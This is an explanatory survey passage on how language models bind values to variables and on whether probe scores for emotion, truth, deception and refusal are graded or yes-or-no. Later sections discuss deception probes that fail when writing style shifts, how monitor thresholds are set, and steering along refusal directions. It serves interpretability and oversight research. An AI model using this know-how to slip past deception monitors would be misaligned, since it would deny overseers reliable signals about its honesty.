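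Scientists usually use "variable" to mean a quantity with a range of values, such as temperature or the day of the week. The curves for weekdays, numbers and character counts encode variables in this sense. Programmers use the word for a named slot that a program can read or overwrite. For example, the instruction `bob = 2` binds the value 2 to the slot `bob`.

A system can encode a quantity without having a slot to store it in, or the reverse. A mercury thermometer encodes temperature but has no slot to store yesterday's temperature. A slot doesn't have to hold a quantity, since Bob's could hold "Wednesday" or "cancelled". To answer "When is Bob's?", a model needs something that works like a slot. To answer "How many days after Ann's is Bob's?", it also needs to represent how the days relate to one another.

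### Why Fodor, Pylyshyn and Marcus wanted slots

In the 1980s, connectionists proposed to explain the mind with networks of simple units joined by weighted connections. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that these networks lacked symbols that combine into larger structures, which they thought any account of thinking requires. They called theories that had such symbols "Classical" and compared the symbols to a language of thought.

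Their best-known argument concerns systematicity. Anyone who can think that Ann's appointment is on Monday and Bob's is on Wednesday can also think that Ann's is on Wednesday and Bob's is on Monday. A classical system guarantees this ability because the two thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement. A network with a single unit for each whole thought does not guarantee it, because the network could have one unit and lack the other.

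*Connectionism and the language of thought* (1994) summarises the resulting dilemma. If connectionist models only associate unstructured representations, they can't account for much of cognition. If they do operate on structured representations, they only describe how the brain implements a classical system, and add nothing new to our understanding of cognition itself. Chater and Oaksford replied to this dilemma in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* (1990), arguing that many connectionists were already building structured representations, so structure couldn't be the main point of disagreement.

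In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), Gary Marcus argued that the mind represents relations between variables, such as the rule that a verb's progressive form is its stem plus "-ing". The rule applies to any stem, including one the speaker has never heard.

Marcus's criticism of multilayer perceptrons, networks in which each layer feeds the next, is easiest to see in a copying task. Suppose we train one to copy four-digit binary numbers using only even numbers. The last digit is always 0, so the connections to the last output unit learn only to produce 0, and the network copies 0111 as 0110. People tend to infer that the output equals the input. Marcus and others reported in 1999 that seven-month-old infants who had heard syllables in a pattern such as ABB listened longer to new syllables that broke the pattern than to ones that followed it.

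In his book, Marcus describes several ways in which neural networks could manipulate symbols, and argues that networks organised to do so are a more plausible basis for cognition than networks that are not.

### Smolensky's tensor products

Smolensky showed in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990) how a network could use vectors to bind values to slots. Each slot has a role vector and each value has a filler vector. To bind them, the network multiplies every number in the role by every number in the filler, which gives a table called an outer product. It then adds the tables for all the bindings.

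Let Ann's role be (1, 0) and Bob's (0, 1), and let the fillers be the positions of Monday and Wednesday on the ring. Four units are enough:

| | Ann's role × first day coordinate | Ann's role × second | Bob's role × first | Bob's role × second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann on Monday | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob on Wednesday | 0 | 0 | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Sum | 1 | 0 | −0.22 | 0.97 |

To read Bob's day, we multiply the first pair of numbers in the sum by the first number in Bob's role, multiply the second pair by the second number, and add the results:

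0 × (1, 0) + 1 × (−0.22, 0.97) = (−0.22, 0.97)

This is Wednesday. If we exchange the appointments, the sum becomes (−0.22, 0.97, 1, 0), so the network can tell the two situations apart.

In this example, the sum gives each person a separate pair of units. When roles overlap, reading one person's day also picks up part of the other's. Suppose Bob's role is (0.6, 0.8), which is not perpendicular to Ann's. The sum is then (0.87, 0.58, −0.18, 0.78), and reading it with Bob's role gives (0.38, 0.97), which is Wednesday plus 0.6 times Monday. This vector points to 69°, closer to Tuesday than to Wednesday.

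We can avoid the error by reading with a different vector, (0, 1.25), which is perpendicular to Ann's role and has a dot product of 1 with Bob's. It recovers (−0.22, 0.97) exactly. Such a vector exists for every role as long as the roles are linearly independent. Three roles in two dimensions can't be linearly independent, so storing three people causes some interference. In *Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems* (1987), Smolensky says that the network saturates gracefully, because recall gets gradually worse as it stores more, instead of failing at a fixed limit.

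If roles and fillers are both on/off, each unit in the table stands for one pair, such as Ann and Monday. If roles overlap, each binding is spread over several units, much as coarse coding spreads one value over several detectors. The method places no restriction on the filler, so it could bind Bob to a point between Tuesday and Wednesday as easily as to a day. The table can get large, though. With 20 perpendicular roles and a six-dimensional loop of days, it would need 120 units.

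### Binding with tags

In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) later examined how trained language models solve the problem. They used a text much like the one about appointments, in which Alice lives in France's capital and Bob in Thailand's. They proposed that a model adds matching tags, which they called binding IDs, to the activations of a name and the corresponding country. In the appointments text, the activation at "Wednesday" would be a vector for Wednesday plus a tag for the second pair, and the activation at "Bob" would carry a matching tag.

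To test this, they estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over 500 texts, then swapped the tags in LLaMA 30B, a Meta model. The table shows how often the model still gave answers that fit the original text.

| Tags exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| On the countries | 0% | 3% |
| On the names | 0% | 1% |
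| On both | 97% | 99% |

Exchanging both sets restored the original answers, as expected if the model only checks whether tags match. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

Tags estimated from one task also worked, to varying degrees, on another. With three pairs in a text and chance at 33%, accuracy was 88% with tags from the same task. It was 80% with tags from a task about fruit, 71% with tags from one about coloured shapes, and only 47% with tags from short biographies. Feng and Steinhardt also found one question-answering task that used a different mechanism. Still, a tag that works for both countries and fruit resembles a slot, which doesn't depend on what it holds.

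A tag that the model merely adds seems too weak to bind anything. The sum of Monday, tag 1, Wednesday and tag 2 is the same whichever day goes with which tag, which is why Smolensky needed products. But a language model doesn't put everything in one sum, because each word has its own activation. The product comes from attention. An attention head compares a query vector *q* from the current position with a key vector *kᵢ* at each earlier position *i*, and uses the results to weight the vectors *vᵢ* that it copies. Without the usual normalisation, the head's output is

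Σ (*q* · *kᵢ*) *vᵢ*

If the keys are the two roles, the copied vectors are the two days and the query is Bob's role, this gives 0 × Monday + 1 × Wednesday. This is the same calculation as reading Bob's day from Smolensky's table, except that the network doesn't have to store the table. Real attention heads turn the comparison scores into positive weights that add up to one, so the output always includes some of Monday. With scores of 0 and 5, Monday's weight is 0.7%.

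### Order of mention as an address

Feng and Steinhardt showed that tags exist but not what distinguishes them. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that the tags largely reflect the order in which a text introduces things. They gave Llama 2 7B lists that put a different object in each of seven boxes, such as coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H, and applied PCA to the activations for the queried box. One component increased with the box's position in the list. When they moved the activation for Box Z along this component in equal steps, the model's answer changed from the coffee to the stone, then to the map and later objects.

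Some objects came up twice, and the model skipped others. Dai and colleagues attribute this to each place in the list covering a range of the component, not a single point. The model therefore treats a continuous axis as a series of slots, like the seven steps around the ring of weekdays.

Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, measured how the activation at the end of a question changes when the question asks about a different item in a list. In the appointments text, this would be the change when "When is Ann's?" becomes "When is Bob's?" Zhou averaged such changes over many texts to get an "ordinal vector" for each pair of places in a list, then added the vector to the activation for a question about a new list of four facts with new names. Qwen2.5-7B gave the answer from the intended place 84.1% of the time, Gemma 3 4B 53.9% and Llama 3.1 8B 36.2%. Random vectors almost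 never worked.

A vector could pass this test if it encoded the order of the names instead of the order of the facts. Zhou distinguished these possibilities with texts such as "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", where Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. Activations for questions about Carol were closer to the typical activation for a second fact in at least 96% of cases.

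Zhou concludes that models find a fact by its order of mention, not by the name in the question. The evidence for order is strong, but the steering tests can't rule out the use of names. Averaging over texts removes anything specific to a name, and the new texts had new names, so a pointer to "Bob" would have had no name to match. Better evidence comes from texts with fixed names, where the name explained at most 10 percentage points more of the variation than order did at the layers Zhou steered.

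The model also has to keep apart several facts about one person, such as Bob's appointment on Wednesday and his flight on Friday. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, found that Llama 3 8B arranges such facts in a grid on a plane, with the person's order along one axis and the relation's order along the other. When they moved the activations of answers to points all over this plane, each answer's score was highest inside its own cell and fell smoothly with distance from the cell's centre. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) examines another index, which marks where a fact holds, as when Ann's diary and the clinic's records give different days for Bob's appointment.

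### Position, name and pointer

Order works less well as an address when the list is long. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, identified three ways in which a model retrieves the right answer, and designed pairs of texts in which these lead to different answers. The following example has the same structure as theirs, but with appointments:

- The original text gives Ann Monday, Joe Tuesday, Pete Wednesday and Tim Thursday, and asks about Tim.
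- The other text gives Joe Monday, Ann Wednesday, Pete Tuesday and Tim Thursday, and asks about Ann.

The researcher takes the activation at the end of the second text, just before the model retrieves the answer, and puts it into the first.

| What the activation carries | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|
| Position: the second person in the list | Tuesday |
| Name: Ann | Monday |
| Pointer to the word "Wednesday" | Wednesday |

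Tests of this kind on nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, used lists of 20 groups. Position almost entirely determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the remaining answers in the middle came from positions near the one the activation carried.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues explain that a model needs a pointer to the answer because it reads from left to right. In "Ann's appointment is on Monday", the activation at "Ann" can't contain anything about Monday, so a model asked "Whose is on Monday?" can't search the names for a matching day. It has to retrieve a pointer to "Ann" first and follow that. If it is asked "When is Ann's?", it can search by name, because the activation at "Monday" can include Ann. As this explanation predicts, models in the experiments relied on pointers when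 the answer came at the beginning of its group and on names when it came at the end.

They also checked that the pointer wasn't the answer itself. When they replaced it with a pointer to a word missing from the original text, the model didn't output that word. The same replacement one layer later did make the model output it.

To see how the mechanisms combine, they fitted a formula to Gemma 2 2B's answers. The formula sums a bell curve around the position, a sharp peak for the name and another for the pointer. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, its predictions scored 0.95 on average. A sharp peak at the position alone scored 0.44, and one for the name or the pointer alone scored at most 0.55. The bell curve had to be wider for the middle of the list.

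This agrees with Zhou's findings that the addresses of later facts are closer together and that an address is easier to reach when its neighbours are further away. Zhou tested lists of up to eight facts, so the two studies differ mainly in list length. Another 2026 paper, *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, also finds separate subspaces for order and words in the vectors that attention compares.

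### Learning to follow variables

It is hard to tell how language models learned to bind values, because they have read a great deal of code and text about appointments. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer with 37.8 million parameters from scratch on 450,000 short programs. Each program had 16 lines such as "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q", followed by a question about one variable. The network had to follow a chain of up to four steps, in this case from z back to 8, and ignore other chains. This is like working out the day of Bob's appointment from Tim's, when Bob's is on the same day as Ann's and Ann's is on the same day as Tim's.

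The network first learned only that the answer is a digit, which gave 12% accuracy. It then reached 56% with shortcuts, mainly answering with the number on the first or second line. Much later, its accuracy rose above 99.9%, including on new programs. By then, attention heads were passing the value from one line of the chain to the next, and one head handled both the second and the third step.

Wu and colleagues also found that the network stored variable names and digits separately. Ten principal components were enough to identify the digits and 26 to identify the names. Swapping only the digit components between two programs produced the expected answer 92% of the time, and swapping the name components did so 87% of the time. This separation of name from content distinguishes a slot from a memorised pair. However, all 26 letters and ten digits appeared in training, so the network generalised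 to new programs but wasn't tested on new symbols, which Marcus's copying task would require.

### What manifolds change in the debate

Learned manifolds don't fit neatly into Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma, which assumes that a network's representations are either unstructured or classical. When the days of the week lie on a ring, Wednesday's position fixes how it relates to every other day, and a network that adds by rotation applies the same operation to every value, as Marcus wanted. But the ring has no parts that combine like words in a sentence, so a network can treat values systematically without having symbols for them.

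This doesn't help with binding, because the network still needs products, tags with attention, or separate subspaces to record which day belongs to which person. The rotation that Haiku uses to compare two counts doesn't solve this either, because it works on quantities that the model already keeps separate.

Someone who favours symbolic theories can read the binding results as confirmation. The models mark facts with addresses that work for new names and new topics, and use those addresses to fetch the facts' contents. Wu's network follows a chain of references as a program would. On this reading, researchers have discovered how a neural network implements a classical memory, and the vectors matter about as much to a theory of thinking as transistors do to a theory of software. Some philosophers add that the language of thought never required symbols to sit next to one another, so tagged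 activations can qualify as a language of thought.

A connectionist can reply that the classical description leaves out how retrieval works. In a computer's memory, address 9 is entirely distinct from address 10, but the models' addresses blur into their neighbours. No single exact address explained Gemma's answers, and Wu's network kept using its first-line shortcut even after it had learned the general method. We need graded quantities to predict this behaviour.

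When a text mentions two people, the symbolic description is nearly exact, as the experiments with exchanged tags showed, and a description in terms of vectors would add little. With 20 people, however, we need the width of the bell curve to predict what the model does when position, name and pointer disagree. The researchers created these disagreements deliberately. In ordinary text all three lead to the same answer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues' scores may make the model seem less like a classical memory than it is in normal use.

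Overwriting could better separate the two readings. Suppose the text continues, "Bob's appointment has moved to Friday." A program would replace Wednesday with Friday in Bob's slot. A language model that processes text from left to right can't change the activation at "Wednesday", because it computed that activation before the new sentence arrived. It has to record Friday separately and use the later record. In 2023, Kim and Schuster found that language models can learn to track changes like this, but that models trained only on text do so inconsistently and get worse as the changes become more complex.

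A researcher could test whether the old value still competes with the new one by giving a model many such texts and counting its mistakes. If the model wrongly answers "Wednesday" far more often than a day the text assigns to no one, the old binding is still active. Strengthening the activation at "Wednesday" should also make that mistake more frequent. A variable in a computer program would show neither effect.

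## Graded and yes-or-no readings of emotion, truthfulness and refusal

For weekdays, numbers and character counts, researchers knew the correct value for each input, so they could check whether the network's activations matched it. Deception, fear and harmfulness have no agreed units. Researchers usually represent each of them by one direction and score an activation by its position along that direction, but the meaning of a middling score is often unclear.

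### Four readings of one score

Suppose a researcher scales the score for "deception" to run from 0 to 1, and an answer gets 0.5. On the *probability* reading, there is a 50% chance that the answer is deceptive. On the *degree* reading, the answer is a half-truth. On the *salience* reading, deception is relevant to the answer's subject, as in an honest summary of a fraud trial. On the *share* reading, half of the answer's sentences are lies, and the score is an average over the answer.

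The choice between these readings matters when summarising many scores or setting a threshold. Every row of the table below has a mean score of 0.1.

| What the answers are like | What the score measures | Answers scoring above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth are wholly deceptive, and they score 1 while the rest score 0 | Probability | A tenth, all deceptive |
| A tenth are wholly deceptive, but every answer scores 0.1 | Probability | None |
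| Every answer is 10% misleading | Degree | None |
| Every answer is honest, and a tenth are about fraud | Salience | A tenth, all honest |
| One sentence in ten of every answer is a lie | Share | None |

The mean alone doesn't show whether the model lies rarely, slightly misleads everyone, or lies once in every answer. A threshold of 0.5 detects only the first problem.

The usual way of building probes doesn't settle whether a concept is graded or yes-or-no. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) follows standard practice by treating each concept as binary and labelling each text 1 or 0. For example, it labels Yelp reviews as positive or negative, although reviewers give one to five stars. It evaluates a probe by its AUROC (how often the probe scores a positive example above a negative one), which depends only on the order of the scores. A probe that gave every honest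 answer 0.01 and every deceptive one 0.02 would have a perfect AUROC, and so would one that gave them 0 and 1.

Training on clear cases can also make a graded quantity look like a switch. Suppose honest and deceptive answers form two bell curves along a direction, each with a standard deviation of 1, and their averages are 4 apart. If both kinds are equally common, the probability that an answer at position *x* is deceptive is

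1/(1 + e^(−4(*x* − 2)))

A logistic probe, the most common kind, estimates the probability that an answer is deceptive. It gives 2% to an answer a quarter of the way from honest to deceptive, 50% to one halfway, and 98% to one three quarters of the way. So if position along the probe's direction measured how misleading an answer was, a quarter-misleading answer would score 0.02, and a researcher would have to use the raw position instead of the probe's output to recover the quarter.

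### Emotion concepts

In April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) reports that, for each of 171 emotion concepts, they assembled a set of short stories in which a character experiences that emotion, and obtained a vector for the concept. They hypothesised that a vector's activation at a token depends on how relevant the emotion is to processing the context and predicting the text that follows.

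On the salience reading, a high score for "fear" need not mean that anyone is very afraid, because fear can be highly relevant to a sentence about overcoming it. We also have to identify whose emotion the score concerns. According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), the model keeps separate representations of the present speaker's emotions and the other speaker's, and the directions for the present speaker overlap with those from stories about third persons.

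Similar emotions have similar vectors, so the 171 vectors do not represent unrelated properties. The main axes of variation approximate valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how agitated or calm it is). Steering with the vectors changed the model's preferences and how often it misbehaved, so the model uses them.

*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a similar arrangement in two open models, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. It mapped the emotions in two dimensions at each layer and compared each map with a database of human ratings of words for valence and arousal. The match was better than chance, judged against shuffled emotion labels, in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32, including all of its last 14.

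These results support treating emotions as points in a space with at least two dimensions, but they concern where fear lies relative to joy or sadness, not how a network represents slight fear and terror. Slight fear and terror could lie at different distances along one direction, making intensity a matter of degree, or they could be neighbouring points, like two shades of red. An arrangement by valence might also come partly from which emotion words occur together, as the circular arrangement of months does.

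*Do bots feel bad?* examines whether the "valence" axis functions as valence in the model's language, preferences and goal-directed action. An axis that only sorted pleasant words from unpleasant ones would have no particular effect on what the model chose. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that models represent emotion concepts that influence behaviour, not as evidence that models feel emotions as people do.

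Even when a probe is trained on graded values, its scale can be wrong. *Stories in Space* (2026) used linear probes for concepts in several domains, including emotions and genres, and found that the probes' predictions were systematically biased. Isotonic regression, which fits the best curve that never decreases, largely removed the bias. The probes had therefore ordered the texts roughly correctly but spaced them incorrectly.

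### Character traits and persona vectors

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 to monitor and control traits such as sycophancy. A persona vector is an ordinary steering vector, computed from a model's responses to prompts that ask it to show a trait and prompts that ask it to avoid the trait. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) argue in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* that the comparison people have made between these vectors and sliders doesn't fit every trait.

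Two models were steered with vectors for 53 traits, and an AI judge rated their responses from 0 to 100. In Qwen3-8B, 28 traits were "steerable", meaning that they scored below 70 without steering and gained at least 10 points at the strongest setting. Another 24 were "natural", meaning that they scored at least 70 without steering and gained at most 10 points. The remaining trait was "intractable".

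These categories don't distinguish graded traits from yes-or-no ones, because a trait that rose evenly and one that jumped halfway through the range could both count as steerable. The natural traits also have a ceiling, so one that starts at 92 can gain at most 8 points, however strongly the model responds.

In *Persona Dosing*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested intermediate levels of a trait. They trained a small network that changes a model's activations according to a description of the trait, and the strength of the change can be adjusted. They measured how strongly the model expressed the trait at each setting and used the resulting curve to choose the setting for a requested score. On new questions in Qwen3-8B, requested sycophancy scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 produced average scores of 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5.

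The strength needed to reach a given score differed between models and changed with further training. A sycophancy score of 40 required a strength of 0.38 in Llama 3.1 8B, 1.11 in Qwen and 0.30 in Gemma 3 4B. After further training of the small network for Qwen, the strength needed for a score of 60 fell from 1.49 to 0.87. Across seven traits, average errors were between 4.7 and 6.2 points for requests within the measured range. Those were 22 of 28 requests for Llama, 20 for Qwen and 14 for Gemma.

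The smooth results do not yet show that sycophancy is graded, because each is an average over 100 answers, ten to each of ten questions. An average of 40 could come from 100 mildly sycophantic answers, or from 40 that score 100 and 60 that score 0. Jin and colleagues say that individual answers can differ from the requested average. They show four answers to one question about modern architecture, ranging from calling the matter nuanced to agreeing emphatically. This suggests that intermediate answers exist, but Jin and colleagues chose their examples for readability.

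The judge's scores have the same ambiguity. Following Chen and colleagues, Jin and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, for a number from 0 to 100 and averaged the possible numbers, weighted by the probability it gave each one. The score is 50 if the model put all its probability on 50, but also if it put half on 0 and half on 100. Even the score of a single answer can therefore reflect uncertainty instead of degree, and the researcher needs the probabilities of the separate numbers to tell which.

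*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) compares three measures of a trait: a rating from 0 to 100, the activation's position along the persona vector averaged over all tokens in the response, and the model's behavior in a game. The average can reflect how many tokens express the trait as well as how strongly they express it, so an answer with one very selfish sentence could have the same average as one that is mildly selfish throughout. The games help to separate these readings. In the Dictator Game, the model decides how many dollars to share, so it can be partly generous. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it can only cooperate or defect, so each choice will look yes-or-no however the activations vary.

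Stronger steering does not always produce more of a trait. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), trait expression rose at small strengths, peaked and then declined, while the answers became less coherent as strength increased. A vector can also affect several traits at once. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that strengthening a "nervous" vector raised nervousness by 83.8 points and carelessness by 15.4.

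*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that steering steadily shifted models' choices between descriptions of opposite personalities. When the prompt described a character, though, the answers stayed consistent with that character at any steering strength. So a steady response in one setting doesn't show that a direction sets the trait's level in every setting.

### Truth and deception

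The probability reading fits simple facts best. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell reported that language models encode whether statements are factual, though their output doesn't always reflect it. Marks and Tegmark looked for directions that separate true statements from false ones. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) follows them in restricting truth to simple, unambiguous statements that anyone can label true or false. Such statements have no degrees of truth, so an intermediate score most naturally reflects uncertainty. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) defines its probe for a binary feature, and the probe outputs either a label or a probability.

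Even here, a single axis from false to true may be too simple. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) trained probes on 16 models to find one direction for "is true" and another for "is false". The effective rank of the pair, which measures how many dimensions the two directions use, would be 1 if they were opposite ends of one axis. The better probe gave 1.93, close to 2. A statement that scores low for truth therefore need not score high for falsehood. For example, a claim about an invented person might score low on both, and a single truth score from 0 to 1 would give it the same value as a false claim.

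Researchers also have to choose which layer of the network to measure truth in. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) covers both facts that a model can recall and statements whose correctness it has to work out. It finds that conclusions depend heavily on the layer, because early activations seem to capture surface features of the text, and probes trained on them generalise poorly.

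Deception is harder to label than truth, since an answer can mislead through emphasis or omission without containing a false sentence. Most probes nevertheless use two classes. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish deceptive arguments from honest ones written by Llama and Qwen models. The probes performed at chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, were 70 to 80% accurate on those above 7 billion, and were over 90% accurate on versions trained to reason before answering.

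They also searched for further directions by repeatedly finding one that predicts deception and removing it from the activations. They found 20 in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in two larger models. The number of directions doesn't measure degrees of deception, since each direction can separate the two classes without ranking the cases in between. Some may track ways of deceiving, and others may track words or topics that happened to be more common in the deceptive arguments.

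Results from 2026 suggest that such correlates are a practical problem. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, reports that probes with an AUROC above 0.96 on clean tests did much worse when the kind of text changed. Training on a wider range of writing styles restored an average AUROC of about 0.98 on styles the probes had not seen, in models with 4 and 27 billion parameters. Kumar therefore attributes the drop to narrow training data rather than a limit of the models.

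This is good evidence that the probes can rank clearly deceptive texts above honest ones in new styles, but it doesn't show whether a half-misleading answer would score halfway. Kumar also compares four accounts of what a probe might find: one direction, a subspace, a cone, or a proxy for the entropy of the model's computation. If the last account is right, a score might not measure deception under any of the four readings.

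### Harmfulness and the decision to refuse

Refusal looks more like a switch, because a chat model usually either helps or declines. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction mediates refusal. Later studies found a more complicated geometry. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) searched for cones, which are sets of all the directions made by adding positive amounts of a few basic ones. In every model tested, it found cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction strengthens refusal.

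Several dimensions can describe the kind of refusal rather than its strength. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 sets of refusals and found that the directions differed. Refusals based on safety or content policy were more similar to one another than to refusals based on the model's lack of an ability or an unclear request. Yet steering with any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing and refusing too often. Analysis with SAEs suggested that this is because all refusals share a core set of features, while other features shape their style.

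*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found a similar division. Adding a direction for either knowledge-based or safety-based refusal generally made models refuse more requests they would otherwise have accepted. In a matched example, the part specific to knowledge made the model say it was refusing because it didn't know something, while the part specific to safety made it cite safety. The evidence therefore fits a common yes-or-no decision combined with a variable for the reason.

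The harmfulness of a request is a different quantity from whether the model will refuse it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at two positions in the prompt of three chat models. Activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful at the last word of the user's instruction, and mainly by whether the model would refuse at the end of the whole prompt, just before the answer.

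Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness and refusal directions have different causal effects. They gave models harmless requests, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, and then asked whether the request could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction tended to make the models answer yes. Steering along the refusal direction usually makes a model refuse the request itself, but the models still answered no to the question about harm. The harmfulness directions also varied more across kinds of risk than the refusal directions did.

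This fits the idea that a model first represents how harmful a request is and then makes a yes-or-no decision, but the measurements don't establish either step. Zhao and colleagues assigned each request to the closer of two cluster centres, though they acknowledge that the real clusters are probably fuzzy and overlap. They then reported averages, so it isn't clear whether individual requests filled the space between the clusters. They also counted a response as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I cannot". This measure makes refusal yes-or-no by construction and has no separate category for responses that help with part of a request.

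Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, examined which information a model uses to decide whether to refuse. Using OLMo-3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, he built a three-dimensional subspace from texts with and without moral content and swapped more and more of it between the requests in 42 matched pairs. Swapping more dimensions changed the model's moral judgments more, but the effect on refusal levelled off at a single direction for harm. About three quarters of what influenced refusal lay outside the moral subspace.

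The leveling off indicates how many dimensions matter, not whether the decision to refuse changes abruptly as a request moves along one of them. Even a single direction can represent finely graded harm. The result may also be specific to OLMo-3, since refusal in Llama 3.1 8B depended on broader moral content.

Refusal rates alone also can't show whether a model refuses at a sharp threshold. Suppose people rate the harm of requests from 0 to 10, and a model refuses whenever its own estimate exceeds 6. If its estimate equals the rating plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, it refuses 16% of requests rated 5, 50% of those rated 6 and 84% of those rated 7. The refusal rate rises smoothly with the rating even though the model applies a sharp threshold to every request.

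### Telling a graded variable from a switch

In a dose-response test, a researcher steers a model by adding increasing multiples of a direction to its activations and measures the output. If the direction controls a graded variable, individual answers should pass through intermediate levels. If it controls a switch, answers should stay near the two extremes while the proportion at each extreme changes. The average can follow the same curve in both cases, so the researcher has to report the distribution of individual answers at each strength to tell them apart.

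Jin and colleagues' experiment comes closest to this test. They could complete it by plotting all 100 answers behind each average and checking whether the judge was certain about the answers in the middle. As with the weekdays, a smooth curve of probabilities would be weak evidence of a graded variable, and a sudden jump would be ambiguous because activation plateaus could also produce one.

Researchers can compare scores read from a model with people's ratings of how strongly a text has a property. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) did something close to this for the plausibility of events, using projections of Gemma 2 9B's activations to predict the share of people who would call an event possible. For cleaning a car, the prediction was 0.99 and the share was 1.0; for cleaning a road, they were 0.94 and 0.97. Estimates based on the model's output probabilities were much lower, at 0.70 and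 0.62.

However, the share of people who say a property applies measures how much they agree, not how strongly it applies. If 97% of participants call cleaning a road possible, that doesn't make it 97% possible. To test degree, researchers would need to ask each person how strongly the property applies, and to separate texts that everyone rates 5 out of 10 from texts that half the raters give 0 and half give 10. If the score follows degree, only the first group should reliably fall in the middle.

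If a network represents a property by degree, inputs of intermediate degree should produce intermediate activations. To test this for harmfulness, a researcher could collect requests for help with small and large dishonesties, such as a thank-you note for an unwanted gift, an excuse for missing a party and a false job reference, and have people rate how harmful each one is. If harmfulness is graded and refusal is a step, activations at the end of the instruction should move steadily along the harmfulness direction as the ratings rise, while activations just before the answer should cluster at the two ends of the refusal direction.

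Researchers should write several versions of each request that differ only in severity and subtract the average across those versions, as in the weekday experiments. They should also score tokens individually, because if a feature is fully on for half the tokens in a text and off for the rest, the average is an intermediate score that no token has.

### Setting thresholds and reporting scores

On the probability reading, the threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. If missing a deceptive answer is nine times as bad as a false alarm, one should flag every answer with a probability of deception above 10%. The probability also has to reflect how common deception is where the probe is used. Suppose a probe trained on equal numbers of honest and deceptive answers assigns an answer a probability of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 1% of answers in use are deceptive, the odds become 9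 × 1/99, or 1 to 11, and the probability falls to about 8%. This is below the 10% threshold, so the answer should not be flagged, although its raw score is far above 0.5.

Setting a threshold on a graded measure of deception means deciding how misleading an answer may be, so it needs examples that people have rated. A report should give the distribution of scores, because the mean can't distinguish slight bias everywhere from rare lies. If the scores only rank answers, even the mean is hard to interpret, and it is better to report how many answers score above a rated example than to say that one model is twice as deceptive as another.

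A deception monitor may give high scores to any text about deception, so it should be tested on honest answers about fraud, undercover police and poker. If these answers score as high as lies, no threshold separates the two, though the score may still help in choosing which answers to examine.

The share reading depends on the length of the text. If 20 tokens of a 1,000-token answer are a lie, and the score is 1 on those tokens and 0 elsewhere, the average is 0.02. Using the highest-scoring sentence instead would catch the lie but produce more false alarms in long answers. If each honest sentence has an independent 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, an honest 50-sentence answer has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. The threshold therefore has to rise with length, and the report should include how much of the text scored above it.

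For all four readings, the result also depends on which prompts the researcher used. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, treats a neuron's reading as a distribution over a declared population of prompts. He varies the factors around a concept at the rates found in a reference collection of text, and expresses each result in units of the neuron's normal spread on ordinary input. He also draws the whole set of prompts twice to estimate the noise from the difference between the two results. A rise in a model's average deception score from 0.10 to 0.12 during training would need the same check, since two samples of prompts might differ by as much for an unchanged model.
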